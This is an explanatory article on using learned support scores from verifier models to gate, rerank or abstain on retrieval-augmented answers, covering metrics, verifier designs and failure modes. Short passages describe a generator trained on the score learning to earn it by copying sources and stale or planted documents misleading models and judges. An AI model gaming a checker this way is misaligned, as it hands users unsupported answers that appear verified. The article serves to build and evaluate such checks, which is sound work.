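# Using a learned support score to accept, reject or rerank generated answers, and how such pipelines fail

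## What is a support score, and what is it used for?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents, such as the web or a company's staff policies. A retriever, in effect a search engine, takes the user's question and returns a few passages from the collection. The language model, called the generator, receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. This lets a system use documents that are newer than the model's training data or were never public. However, the answer may still misrepresent a passage or include something the model learned in training that no passage contains.

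A verifier is another model that looks for such errors. It takes the question, a candidate answer and the evidence (the passages to check against, usually the ones the retriever found) and estimates whether the evidence supports the answer. The verifier in *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient. "Insufficient" covers everything else, such as a missing step in the reasoning or passages that conflict. A verifier of this kind learns from labelled examples and usually also outputs a support score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports the answer.

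Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that returns such a score. Its example supplies two short texts about the film *Titanic*. An answer naming James Cameron as director and 1997 as the release year scores 0.99. An answer that replaces the release year with the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly correct claim as unsupported, so correctly naming Winslet does not raise the score.

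Google describes this number as a rough approximation of the fraction of claims that the texts support. The *SURE-RAG* score is an estimated probability that the answer as a whole is supported, minus a penalty for uncertainty. The two scores can differ widely on long answers. A ten-sentence answer with one invented sentence should score about 0.9 under Google's definition and near zero under *SURE-RAG*'s.

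### Reporting quality and deciding what the user sees

A developer can use the score only for reporting, for example by running the verifier over last week's answers to see what share scored low, without changing anything for users. The developer can also use it to control what users see. Amazon's Bedrock service has one setting that chooses between these uses. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, BLOCK replaces a failing answer with a stock message, while NONE leaves the answer unchanged and returns only the detection result.

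A gate is a rule that releases an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. If an answer fails, the system may send it to a human reviewer, return it to the generator for revision, or abstain, either by giving no answer or by telling the user that the evidence does not settle the question. The other common control is reranking, in which the generator writes several candidates and the system shows the one with the highest score.

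Both forms were in place by 2022, when Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quoted its sources. GopherCite drew many answers, scored each with a model trained on human ratings, and showed the best. It used the same score to decide when to decline. Human raters found 80% of its answers good on a set of factual questions, and 90% once it declined the third of questions about which it was least sure. (Its score predicted which answer raters would prefer overall, and support was only part of that.)

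A verifier can be good enough for reporting the share of supported answers and still be a poor gate. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10. Its estimate of the share is exactly right because the errors cancel, but a gate built on it still shows users 10 unsupported answers and withholds 10 supported ones. Reranking is even more vulnerable to these errors because it picks the candidate with the highest score. If the verifier scores an unsupported candidate above the rest, reranking will select it.

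### An invented example: parental leave

The following example, including its scores, is invented. An employee asks a company's staff assistant how much parental leave a part-time employee gets. The retriever returns three passages. Passages 1 and 2 come from the current policy. Passage 1 sets leave for full-time staff at 16 weeks, and passage 2 sets leave for part-time staff at a pro rata share of the full-time entitlement. Passage 3 sets leave for part-time staff at 12 weeks, but it comes from a handbook that the company has since replaced. Nothing in its text indicates how old it is. The generator writes three candidate answers.

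| Candidate answer | Where it comes from | Support score | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | Passage 1, which covers full-time staff only | 0.82 | No | No |
| A pro rata share of 16 weeks | Passages 1 and 2 together | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 weeks | Passage 3, the outdated handbook | 0.91 | Yes | No |

A gate at 0.7 releases all three answers, and reranking shows the employee "12 weeks". Raising the gate to 0.8 makes things worse, because it blocks the only correct answer and still passes both wrong ones. No threshold on these scores accepts only the correct answer. The two wrong answers are wrong for different reasons.

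### Relevance, sufficiency, support and truth

A passage is relevant if it is on the topic of the question. All three passages about parental leave are relevant, the outdated one included. Replaced policies tend to be, because a new version keeps most of the old wording. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a benchmark built from successive versions of policy documents, exploits this to create passages that closely resemble the right one and no longer apply. (Product documentation sometimes uses the word differently. In AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question.)

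Sufficiency is a stricter requirement. Passage 1 alone doesn't establish what part-time staff get, and passage 2 alone gives a share without what it is a share of, but together they answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its passages as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the passages. This doesn't depend on any proposed answer, so passages 1 and 2 are sufficient even when the generator answers "16 weeks". Sufficiency and support for a particular answer also differ when measured. On 115 hand-labelled examples, a model that tested whether the passages entailed the dataset's reference answer missed 27% of the cases that human annotators had marked sufficient.

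Support is a relation between a particular answer and the evidence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for it by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the statement. For example, the statement "part-time staff get 12 weeks" passes when the passage is the old handbook, because a reader would affirm "According to the old handbook, part-time staff get 12 weeks."

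Definitions differ on how to treat the conflict between passage 3 and the other two. Google's service counts a claim as supported if at least one of the supplied texts backs it, and the leave table follows that rule. Qiu et al. and Joren et al. would both call a set of texts with an unresolved conflict insufficient. This stricter rule would reject "12 weeks", but because passage 3 has no date, it would also reject the correct answer.

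Truth is a separate matter from support, and Rashkin and colleagues expressly leave it out because judging factuality also requires judging the source. But the raters whose labels trained GopherCite were told to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. Under those instructions, a personnel manager would reject "12 weeks" and an outside contractor would accept it, so a score learned from such labels mixes support with the raters' own knowledge. Even so, Menick and colleagues concluded from a test on misleading questions that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

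A source can support a wrong answer if the source is outdated. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, took questions that models answered correctly without retrieval and added one genuine but superseded document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones that the document supported, and a Qwen model changed 37%. A verifier can miss such errors even when it is given the newer document. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave language models both an old internet standard and its replacement, and asked them to check answers that cited the old one. Given only the two texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the problem in 23 of 24 answers. It caught 1 when it was also given an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. Sources can have other defects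 too, and the evaluation toolkit *AuditKIT* (2026) includes checks for misattributed sources and sources that the user had no right to see.

True answers without support are also common. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient, mostly, they believe, because the models had already learned the answer. A pipeline that strictly requires support rejects these answers, which may not be a loss where users need to be able to check them.

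### The generator's own confidence

A generator's output can also be used to estimate its confidence. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes the two usual measures. One is the average probability that the model assigned to each token (word or word fragment) of its answer. The other, used when the provider hides those probabilities, is the share of repeated samples that match the most common answer. Neither measure compares the answer with the passages.

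*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) shows how agreement among sampled answers can mislead. One test question asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt. The answer is Seti I. Retrieval centred on Ramesses II, whose temple stands nearby, and the generator answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples, although the retrieved passages contradicted it. Across six sets of questions, the samples showed no disagreement for 59% of the wrong answers under ordinary retrieval and 42% under retrieval from a knowledge graph. The rank correlation between the agreement score and the evidence score was 0.03, close to zero. That figure is specific to these two scores, one of which is a lightweight check, and a stronger verifier's scores might correlate more closely with agreement.

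Confidence and support are different signals, so a system can gain from using both. Joren and colleagues fed a model's self-rated confidence and a sufficiency label into a small statistical model that decided when to abstain. On one dataset, this raised the accuracy of the answers Gemma 27B gave by over 10% at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone. It added nothing on another dataset, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time. The combination would not help with the old handbook either, because a generator that relies on passage 3 could write "12 weeks" every time with both high confidence and high support.

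### Counting the errors of a gate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the staff assistant writes one answer to each of 200 questions, reviewers label each answer as supported or not, and the gate is set at 0.7.

| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score at least 0.7) | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Rejected | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The true-acceptance rate is the share of supported answers that the verifier accepts, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of unsupported answers that it accepts, 30 of 100, or 30%. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, 120 of 200, or 60%. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are not supported: 30 of 120, or 25%. For a threshold $\tau$, with $A_\tau$ the set of answers scoring at least $\tau$ and $N$ the number of questions,

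$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau|}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{unsupported answers in } A_\tau}{|A_\tau|}.$$

Moving the threshold trades one against the other, and where to put it depends on what each kind of error costs.

The acceptance rates describe the verifier, whereas selective risk also depends on how often the generator's answers have support in the first place. If $T$ is the true-acceptance rate, $F$ the false-acceptance rate and $\pi$ the share of all answers that are supported, then

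$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{F(1-\pi)}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the assistant moves to a department whose policies are badly documented, so that only 40 of its 200 answers are supported. If both acceptance rates stay the same, the gate releases 36 supported and 48 unsupported answers, and selective risk rises from 25% to 57%. Users would notice the increase, even though the verifier is no worse than before. Answers can also be wrong when selective risk is zero, because these figures count any supported answer as a success, including "12 weeks", which passage 3 supports.

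A support score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are supported, and likewise for other scores. If 40 of the assistant's answers score close to 0.8, about 32 of them should be supported. If only 24 are, the score is overconfident in that range. Reranking does not need calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores. A gate with a fixed threshold is more sensitive to miscalibration, because it accepts more answers when every score is inflated. This definition assumes that the score estimates a probability, so it does not directly apply to a score like Google's, which approximates a fraction of claims.

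### Five kinds of failure

Pipelines that act on a support score fail in five main ways.

- The score can be miscalibrated, so that a threshold meant to keep unsupported answers rare releases many more of them than the developer planned.
- The verifier can rely on a shortcut such as word overlap or a confident tone, although support, in the phrase of *GroundedGEO* (2026), is "a relation between claims and records".
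- Repeated sampling can work against the verifier, because each extra candidate is another chance for an unsupported answer to hit one of its errors and come out on top.
- Training the generator on the score can teach it to earn the score cheaply, for instance by copying sentences from the sources, which *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that a support reward pays for.
- A bad answer can reach the user despite the check, because the evidence was out of date or because, as AWS warns of streamed replies, the user has the text before the verdict arrives.

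## How does a verifier produce the score?

Most verifiers start by using a model to score one claim against one text. When the answer makes several claims, or the retriever found several passages, a further rule combines these scores into one score for the answer. Four kinds of model can score a claim against a text, and they differ mainly in what they learned from.

### Models trained on entailment

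In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means that a reader who accepts the premise would also accept the hypothesis. *Contradiction* means that the two texts cannot both be true. *Neutral* means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Passage 2 of the parental-leave example gives part-time staff a pro rata share of the full-time entitlement. It entails "part-time staff get some leave" and contradicts "part-time staff get no leave". It is neutral on "part-time staff get 8 weeks" because it doesn't state the full-time figure.

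An NLI verifier takes the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The usual model is a cross-encoder, which receives both texts as one sequence with a separator between them, so it can compare every word of the claim with every word of the evidence. Retrievers usually encode questions and passages separately, which is faster but coarser. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the cross-encoder format to fine-tune SciBERT, a small model for scientific text, starting from as few as 957 labelled pairs in one experiment. An NLI model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of entailment is the support score.

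Such models are cheap to run, but those trained only on NLI data do poorly on text from language models. The evidence comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* (2024) assembled from ten datasets in which human annotators had labelled whether a document supports a claim. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected:

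$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{T + (1 - F)}{2},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the true- and false-acceptance rates. A verifier that accepts everything gets 50%. The staff assistant's invented gate, with $T$ at 90% and $F$ at 30%, gets 80%. A 770-million-parameter model trained on 163,000 NLI examples scored 61.4%, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as many scored 61.0%. The MiniCheck team blamed the training data. In their view, NLI datasets don't reflect how complex such checking is, because one generated sentence may hold several facts and the evidence for a single fact may lie in several sentences.

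### Small checkers trained on synthetic errors

To fix this, the team had GPT-4 write harder training pairs. They split a human-written claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote a document that paraphrased all of these sentences and so supported the claim. Next, it rewrote the document without one of the sentences, which left one fact unsupported. In the leave example, a document containing passages 1 and 2 would support "a pro rata share of 16 weeks", and a version without passage 1 would not. The two documents are very similar but have opposite labels, so a model can't tell them apart by topic. In a second method, the team deleted one sentence at a time from real documents and had GPT-4 relabel the claims.

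These methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 NLI examples, with both contradiction and neutral labeled as unsupported, and trained a 770-million-parameter model that outputs a number from 0 to 1. *MiniCheck* reports 74.7% balanced accuracy for this model, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with the small model and $107 in fees with GPT-4.

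The labels merge contradiction with neutral, so a gate that uses the score can't distinguish an answer that the evidence refutes from one that it merely fails to establish. The team also observed that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the gate's threshold have little effect.

Later checkers follow the same plan with larger models. *FISCAL* (2025) fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on synthetic claims about financial documents, training it to answer with the single word "yes" or "no".

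### Language models as verifiers

A general language model can check claims with no training on support labels at all. The prompt contains the evidence, the claim and an instruction to judge from the evidence alone. If the model must reply "yes" or "no", the probabilities it assigns to the two words give a score:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

The choice of model makes a large difference. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims with their citations. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 53.9, and the version with 405 billion scored 78.3.

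The formula works only if the provider returns the probabilities. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found that OpenAI's interface does not return them for GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model. A developer can still accept or reject answers based on Astra's verdict, but has no score for adjusting a threshold or reranking candidates.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which take the claim and the evidence as separate fields and return one of the permitted answers with a probability, without writing any text. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, gave the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to Astra and to a decision model named Jev. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, a difference too small to show which is better on this sample. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents. However, Jev accepted 46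 of the 198 claims that annotators had marked unsupported, while Astra accepted 28. Jev offset this by rejecting fewer supported claims, but that helps little if a developer mainly wants to stop unsupported answers.

### Reward models trained on human ratings

GopherCite, the DeepMind system that quoted its sources, used a reward model. The input is a question, an answer and the quoted evidence, and the training labels are human ratings. Raters often compare two answers rather than mark each one. The model then learns a number $r$ for every answer such that

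$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. That is harmless in reranking, but for a gate the developer has to use labelled answers to set the threshold. The model costs about as much to run as any other language model of its size, and most of the extra expense is the raters' time. The comparisons below do not include a reward model of this kind, so they can't show how it ranks against the other designs.

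### How accurate current verifiers are

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims, so the 2024 figures in this table are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

| Verifier | Design | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 770M (2024) | Trained on NLI data only | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck, 770M (2024) | Synthetic pairs plus NLI data | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Prompted language model | 75.3% |
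| Qwen3-32B (2025) | General language model | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max, 27B (2026) | Decision model | 79.45% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | Three models combined | 79.51% |

The Qwen figure comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last two come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system in the bottom row, took the published scores from the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. They report a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for their system, which includes nimble's score, and they do not claim a lead.

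GauntletScore also reports separate acceptance rates for supported and unsupported claims, which are more useful for planning a gate. One of its decision models, used alone, accepted 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, close to the invented gate in the staff-assistant example. The full system accepted 82% and 23%. If half of a generator's answers are supported, the single model would have a selective risk of 27% at 61% coverage. The full system would have a selective risk of 22% at 52% coverage, so about one in five of the answers it released would be unsupported, even though it matches the best verifier on the leaderboard.

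*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares three of the designs on the same sentences. It scores each by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the verifier ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Verifier | RAGTruth (mixed tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
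|---|---|---|---|
| NLI cross-encoder | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted model, 14B | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The prompted model was the most accurate on all three sets, but on RAGTruth it needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. MiniCheck's advantage over the NLI model nearly vanished on RAGBench, which has the longest contexts of the three. Bouke truncated about a quarter of its cases to fit a length limit, so some of the evidence was missing.

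### Splitting the answer and the evidence

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported claims, so many pipelines first split it into separate claims. The simplest way is to split it into sentences. A finer method uses a language model to break each sentence into atomic facts. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence saying that airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". The sentence contains four facts, one of which is unsupported because the expert in the source interview concedes the point about weather, so the whole sentence should fail.

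A fact may be unclear outside its answer. For example, "They get 12 weeks" has to become "part-time staff get 12 weeks" before anyone can check it, so some pipelines add a step to rewrite such facts. The number of checks also grows with the number of facts and documents. Biographies of 110–150 words contain 26–41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130–205 checks per answer.

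The usual way to recombine the results is a logical AND. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split claims, counts a claim as supported only if all of its subclaims are. With numerical scores, taking the minimum has the same effect. The rule is stricter for longer answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of supported claims and errs independently on each claim. An answer with ten claims, all supported, then passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If one of the ten is unsupported and the verifier accepts 30% of such claims, the answer passes with probability $0.95^{9} \times 0.3$, or about 19%.

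Splitting does not always improve accuracy. In the MiniCheck team's test, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but doubled the cost, and it lowered their own model's accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%. Hobbs and Hinson found a clearer benefit on summaries of full-length news articles, where their system corrected 15 errors that one of its component models made on its own. Eight of those corrections came from checking a summary sentence by sentence. However, that set has only 57 unsupported claims. On WiCE, the same system accepted 71% of supported claims, while the component model accepted 88%. Most of the WiCE errors they sampled came from being too strict, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase. Splitting seems best suited to long texts that are mostly right but have one wrong detail.

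Long evidence raises a similar problem, because small verifiers accept only a limited amount of text. The pipeline cuts the evidence into passages $D_1, \dots, D_k$, scores the claim $c$ against each, and commonly keeps the highest score:

$$s(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c).$$

This rule assumes that a single passage can establish the claim. The MiniCheck team stated this assumption and found no need to relax it on their datasets. In Bouke's comparison, MiniCheck reached 0.831 on RAGTruth when it received the whole context and 0.792 when it scored five chunks separately and kept the best score. Scoring by chunk reduced its advantage over the NLI model by about a third.

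### Where the maximum and the mean go wrong

The next table gives invented pair scores for two of the staff assistant's candidate answers.

| Candidate | Passage | Support | Refute | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pro rata share of 16 weeks | 1 (full-time: 16 weeks) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| | 2 (part-time: pro rata) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| | 3 (old handbook: 12 weeks) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
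| 16 weeks | 1 (full-time: 16 weeks) | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 2 (part-time: pro rata) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| | 3 (old handbook: 12 weeks) | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Passages 1 and 2 establish the pro rata answer only together. Its highest support score from either one is 0.45, so a gate at 0.7 rejects it. The answer's earlier score of 0.74 would require a verifier that scores it against both passages at once. The answer "16 weeks" passes the gate because its maximum is 0.82, from the passage about full-time staff. When the evidence has two necessary parts, taking the maximum can therefore reject an answer supported by both parts together and accept one supported by only a single part.

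Averaging over passages blocks "16 weeks", whose average support is only 0.29, but it also weakens contradictions. Passage 3 refutes "16 weeks" at 0.92, yet the average refutation over three passages is 0.37, only slightly higher than the averages for support and neutral. Suppose the retriever returns seven more passages about how to apply for leave, each scored 0.96 for neutral and 0.02 for both support and refutation. Average refutation then falls to 0.13, and the verdict changes from refuted to neutral even though passage 3 still contradicts the answer.

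Averaging the support scores can also let a contradicted answer through. Suppose the retriever finds four near-identical pages of the old handbook, which each support "12 weeks" with a score of 0.91, and one new notice that abolishes the 12-week rule and scores only 0.02. The mean is 0.73, which is high enough to pass the gate.

### Combining the pair scores with SURE-RAG

Qiu and colleagues designed SURE-RAG to replace the maximum and the mean with a learned rule. It works in four steps.

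1. A cross-encoder scores every combination of a claim and a passage. Each pair receives three probabilities, for support, refutation and neutral, as in the table above.
2. The system summarises all the pairs in four blocks of features. *Coverage* records whether the central claims have support. *Relation strength* contains the highest support, the highest refutation and the average neutral probability. *Uncertainty* measures how spread out the probabilities are and how far the passages disagree or conflict. An optional *retrieval* block adds the retriever's own uncertainty.
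3. A logistic regression, a simple model that weights the features and adds them up, converts them into probabilities that the answer as a whole is supported, refuted or lacks sufficient evidence.
4. The score is $s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u$, where $u$ combines several signs of uncertainty and $\beta$ sets how much they count. The system answers only if "supported" is the likeliest label and $s$ reaches the threshold.

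For example, if $P(\text{supported}) = 0.78$, $u = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score is 0.68. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would withhold this answer, but would have released it if it had used the probability alone.

Qiu and colleagues built a test set of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They kept the full evidence for some examples, removed a necessary fact or substituted irrelevant passages in others, and altered the answer in the rest so that the evidence refuted it. Their main measure is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of its assignments that are correct with the share of its true cases that the verifier finds.

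| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Maximum over passages | 0.5948 |
| Mean over passages | 0.6516 |
| SURE-RAG without the retrieval block | 0.8370 |
| Cross-encoder reading all passages at once | 0.8888 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.8951 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 |

The maximum and the mean used the same pair scores as SURE-RAG, so the large gap between them and SURE-RAG comes from how it combines those scores. The training labels may explain how it can detect a missing passage without processing two passages together. Qiu and colleagues labelled each passage containing a necessary fact as "support", even when it did not establish the answer alone. The pair score therefore indicates whether a passage contains a necessary fact, and the logistic regression can in effect count such passages. With about five passages per example, losing one of two necessary passages raises the average neutral probability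 from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which a simple model can detect.

SURE-RAG's advantage over the plain cross-encoder is less secure. Its retrieval block uses scores produced when the dataset was built, and without them SURE-RAG drops to 0.8370, below the cross-encoder's 0.8888. It still has the advantage that a developer can inspect the features behind a decision.

As a gate, the uncalibrated SURE-RAG had lower selective risk than the mean at 30% coverage, but not at 70%. When each system answered only the 30% of examples it scored highest, selective risk was 0.1642 with SURE-RAG and 0.2588 with the mean. At 70% coverage, it was 0.5457 with SURE-RAG and 0.5350 with the mean.

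### The reversal on HaluBench

Qiu and colleagues also compared SURE-RAG with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that they prompted to give one of the three labels. On 438 of the HotpotQA examples, SURE-RAG scored 0.8951 and GPT-4o scored 0.7284. GPT-4o did better on HaluBench, a set of natural answers with pass or fail labels, where its F1 on the failing answers was 0.7389, compared with 0.3343 for SURE-RAG.

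Some of this loss comes from HaluBench's longer answers, different labels and unfamiliar subjects. But the best simple pooling rule reached 0.4863 with the same cross-encoder, so the learned combination that had given SURE-RAG its advantage on its own benchmark made it worse than pooling on HaluBench. This fits the counting explanation, since a rule tuned to examples with about five passages and one missing piece has little useful information when answers fail in other ways.

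A ranking of verifiers therefore holds for the errors that a benchmark contains. HotpotQA-style tests are full of missing steps, while LLM-AggreFact has few. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed the reasoning that LLM-AggreFact claims require and found that most need only a directly matching piece of text. Claims that require combining several sentences made up a small fraction. A verifier could score 79% there and still fail on passages 1 and 2 of the leave policy. A developer who has to choose one would learn more from a few hundred labelled answers from the system's own traffic, provided that they include the kinds of error users actually meet. (Benchmarks built by editing evidence can also contain shortcuts, as Qiu and colleagues found in a pilot on scientific claims.)

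### The quality of the training labels

The quality of synthetic training data depends on the accuracy of its labels. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o audit 300 altered answers labeled as refuted, and it confirmed 260 of the labels. Some of the other 40 may be GPT-4o's own mistakes, but at worst 13% of these labels are wrong.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks an answer while the generator is still reasoning. The generator writes one step at a time, each a link between two things, such as "part-time staff – receive – a pro rata share". The verifier, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, compares each step with the passages. If the step lacks support, the verifier returns an explanation and advice, and the generator tries again. Over three sets of multi-step questions and five generators, the verifier raised average answer accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the generators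 checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%.

The training examples came from public question sets, and Kwon and colleagues first filtered out faulty questions. A large language model extracted the links stated in each question's reference passages and searched for a chain from the question to the official answer. If it found none, they removed the question as unverifiable, which excluded 3–11% of the training questions, depending on the set. They then trained a second verifier on the 11,500 clean examples plus 5,300 unverifiable ones. All five generators did worse with this verifier, averaging 83.0% instead of the 85.6% they averaged with the verifier trained only on clean examples, probably because the flawed examples taught it to approve steps that the passages do not establish.

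The experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary label noise. Unverifiable examples made up nearly a third of the enlarged training set, several times their natural share. The test questions had also passed the same filter, which favours the verifier trained on filtered data. The figures are for the generators' final answers, so they measure the verifier's accuracy only indirectly.

Another change to the data had a similar effect with far fewer examples. Kwon and colleagues trained an initial verifier, looked for mistakes it kept making, such as confusing entities with similar names, and added 848 examples aimed at those mistakes. This raised average accuracy by 2.9 points.

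## How is the score built into retrieval and generation?

When a verifier wrongly rejects an answer, the harm depends on what the pipeline does next. Do Rosario and Atef list the usual consequences as a retry, an escalation or a hedge shown to the user. A wrong acceptance does much the same harm in every design, because the user receives an unsupported answer that appears to have passed a check. Developers build the score into pipelines in seven common ways and often combine them.

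In the pseudocode below, `q` is the question, `E` the evidence, `a` an answer and `t` the threshold. `support(q, a, E)` returns the support score.

### Accept or abstain

```
E = retrieve(q)
a = generate(q, E)
if support(q, a, E) >= t: show a
else: abstain
```

This gate needs only the score and a threshold, as in Amazon's BLOCK setting. When it wrongly rejects an answer, the user doesn't receive an answer the system had already found. In the staff-assistant example, the gate rejected 10 of the 100 supported answers, so the 10 employees who asked would have to look up the policy themselves.

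Any improvement comes from the score alone, because the system does no extra retrieval or generation. Do Rosario and Atef measured the effect with Jev, the decision model described above. Of the claims Jev accepted, 84.1% were supported. When they ignored Jev's low-confidence verdicts, this share rose to 91.3% with 56% of the claims left, and to 97.1% with 35% left. The false-acceptance rate fell from 23.2% to 2.1%. The remaining claims include some that Jev confidently rejected, so a system that showed only accepted claims would release fewer than 35%.

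### Rerank the candidates, then gate the winner

```
E = retrieve(q)
candidates = N answers from generate(q, E)
best = the candidate with the highest support(q, a, E)
if support(q, best, E) >= t: show best
else: abstain
```

DeepMind's GopherCite used this pattern in 2022, together with most of the parts that later systems use. It sent the question to Google Search and generated up to 64 answers, each based on one of the search results and accompanied by a quotation. The software restricted quotations to text that appears word for word in the source. This prevented invented quotations but not irrelevant ones, so Menick and colleagues also asked human raters whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation was enough to support all of it, and which of two answers they preferred. They then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 of these rated pairs. Its input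 was the question, the answer and the quotation, without the rest of the document.

GopherCite used the reward model's score for reranking, abstention and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning trained the generator to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For abstention, GopherCite applied one threshold to all questions. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

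| GopherCite version (2022) | Factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, no reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanation), after reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| With abstention on about 30% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

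These historical results come from just over 100 questions of each kind, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. Reranking gave the largest gain on factual questions, from 50.4% to 80.0%. That gain needed both the extra answers and the score, since a random choice among the 64 answers should do about as well as a single answer. Some of the gain may also come from reading more documents, because the 64 answers drew on different search results.

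Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points without extra work at question time, but on factual questions it did not improve on reranking alone. Menick and colleagues suggest that the training made the answers less varied, which left fewer distinct answers to rerank. The reward model's score worked better than the generator's own probability for its answer for deciding when to abstain.

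Raters only compared answers to the same question, so their comparisons did not put scores for different questions on a common scale. A single threshold for accepting answers still worked well, perhaps because the reward model also learned to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported. Developers should set the threshold using the highest-scoring answer to each question, since the highest of 64 scores is usually well above a typical answer's score.

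Wrongly ranking one supported answer below another does no harm. But if the gate wrongly rejects the top-scoring answer, the system discards every candidate, because none of the others scored higher. The user then gets no answer after waiting for the system to generate 64.

GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer, so it could not have backed "a pro rata share of 16 weeks", which needs passages 1 and 2. Its quotations could also support false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of such misleading questions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful.

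### Delete unsupported claims and keep the rest

```
for each claim c in split(a):
    if support(q, c, E) < t: delete c from a
if a still answers q: show a
else: abstain
```

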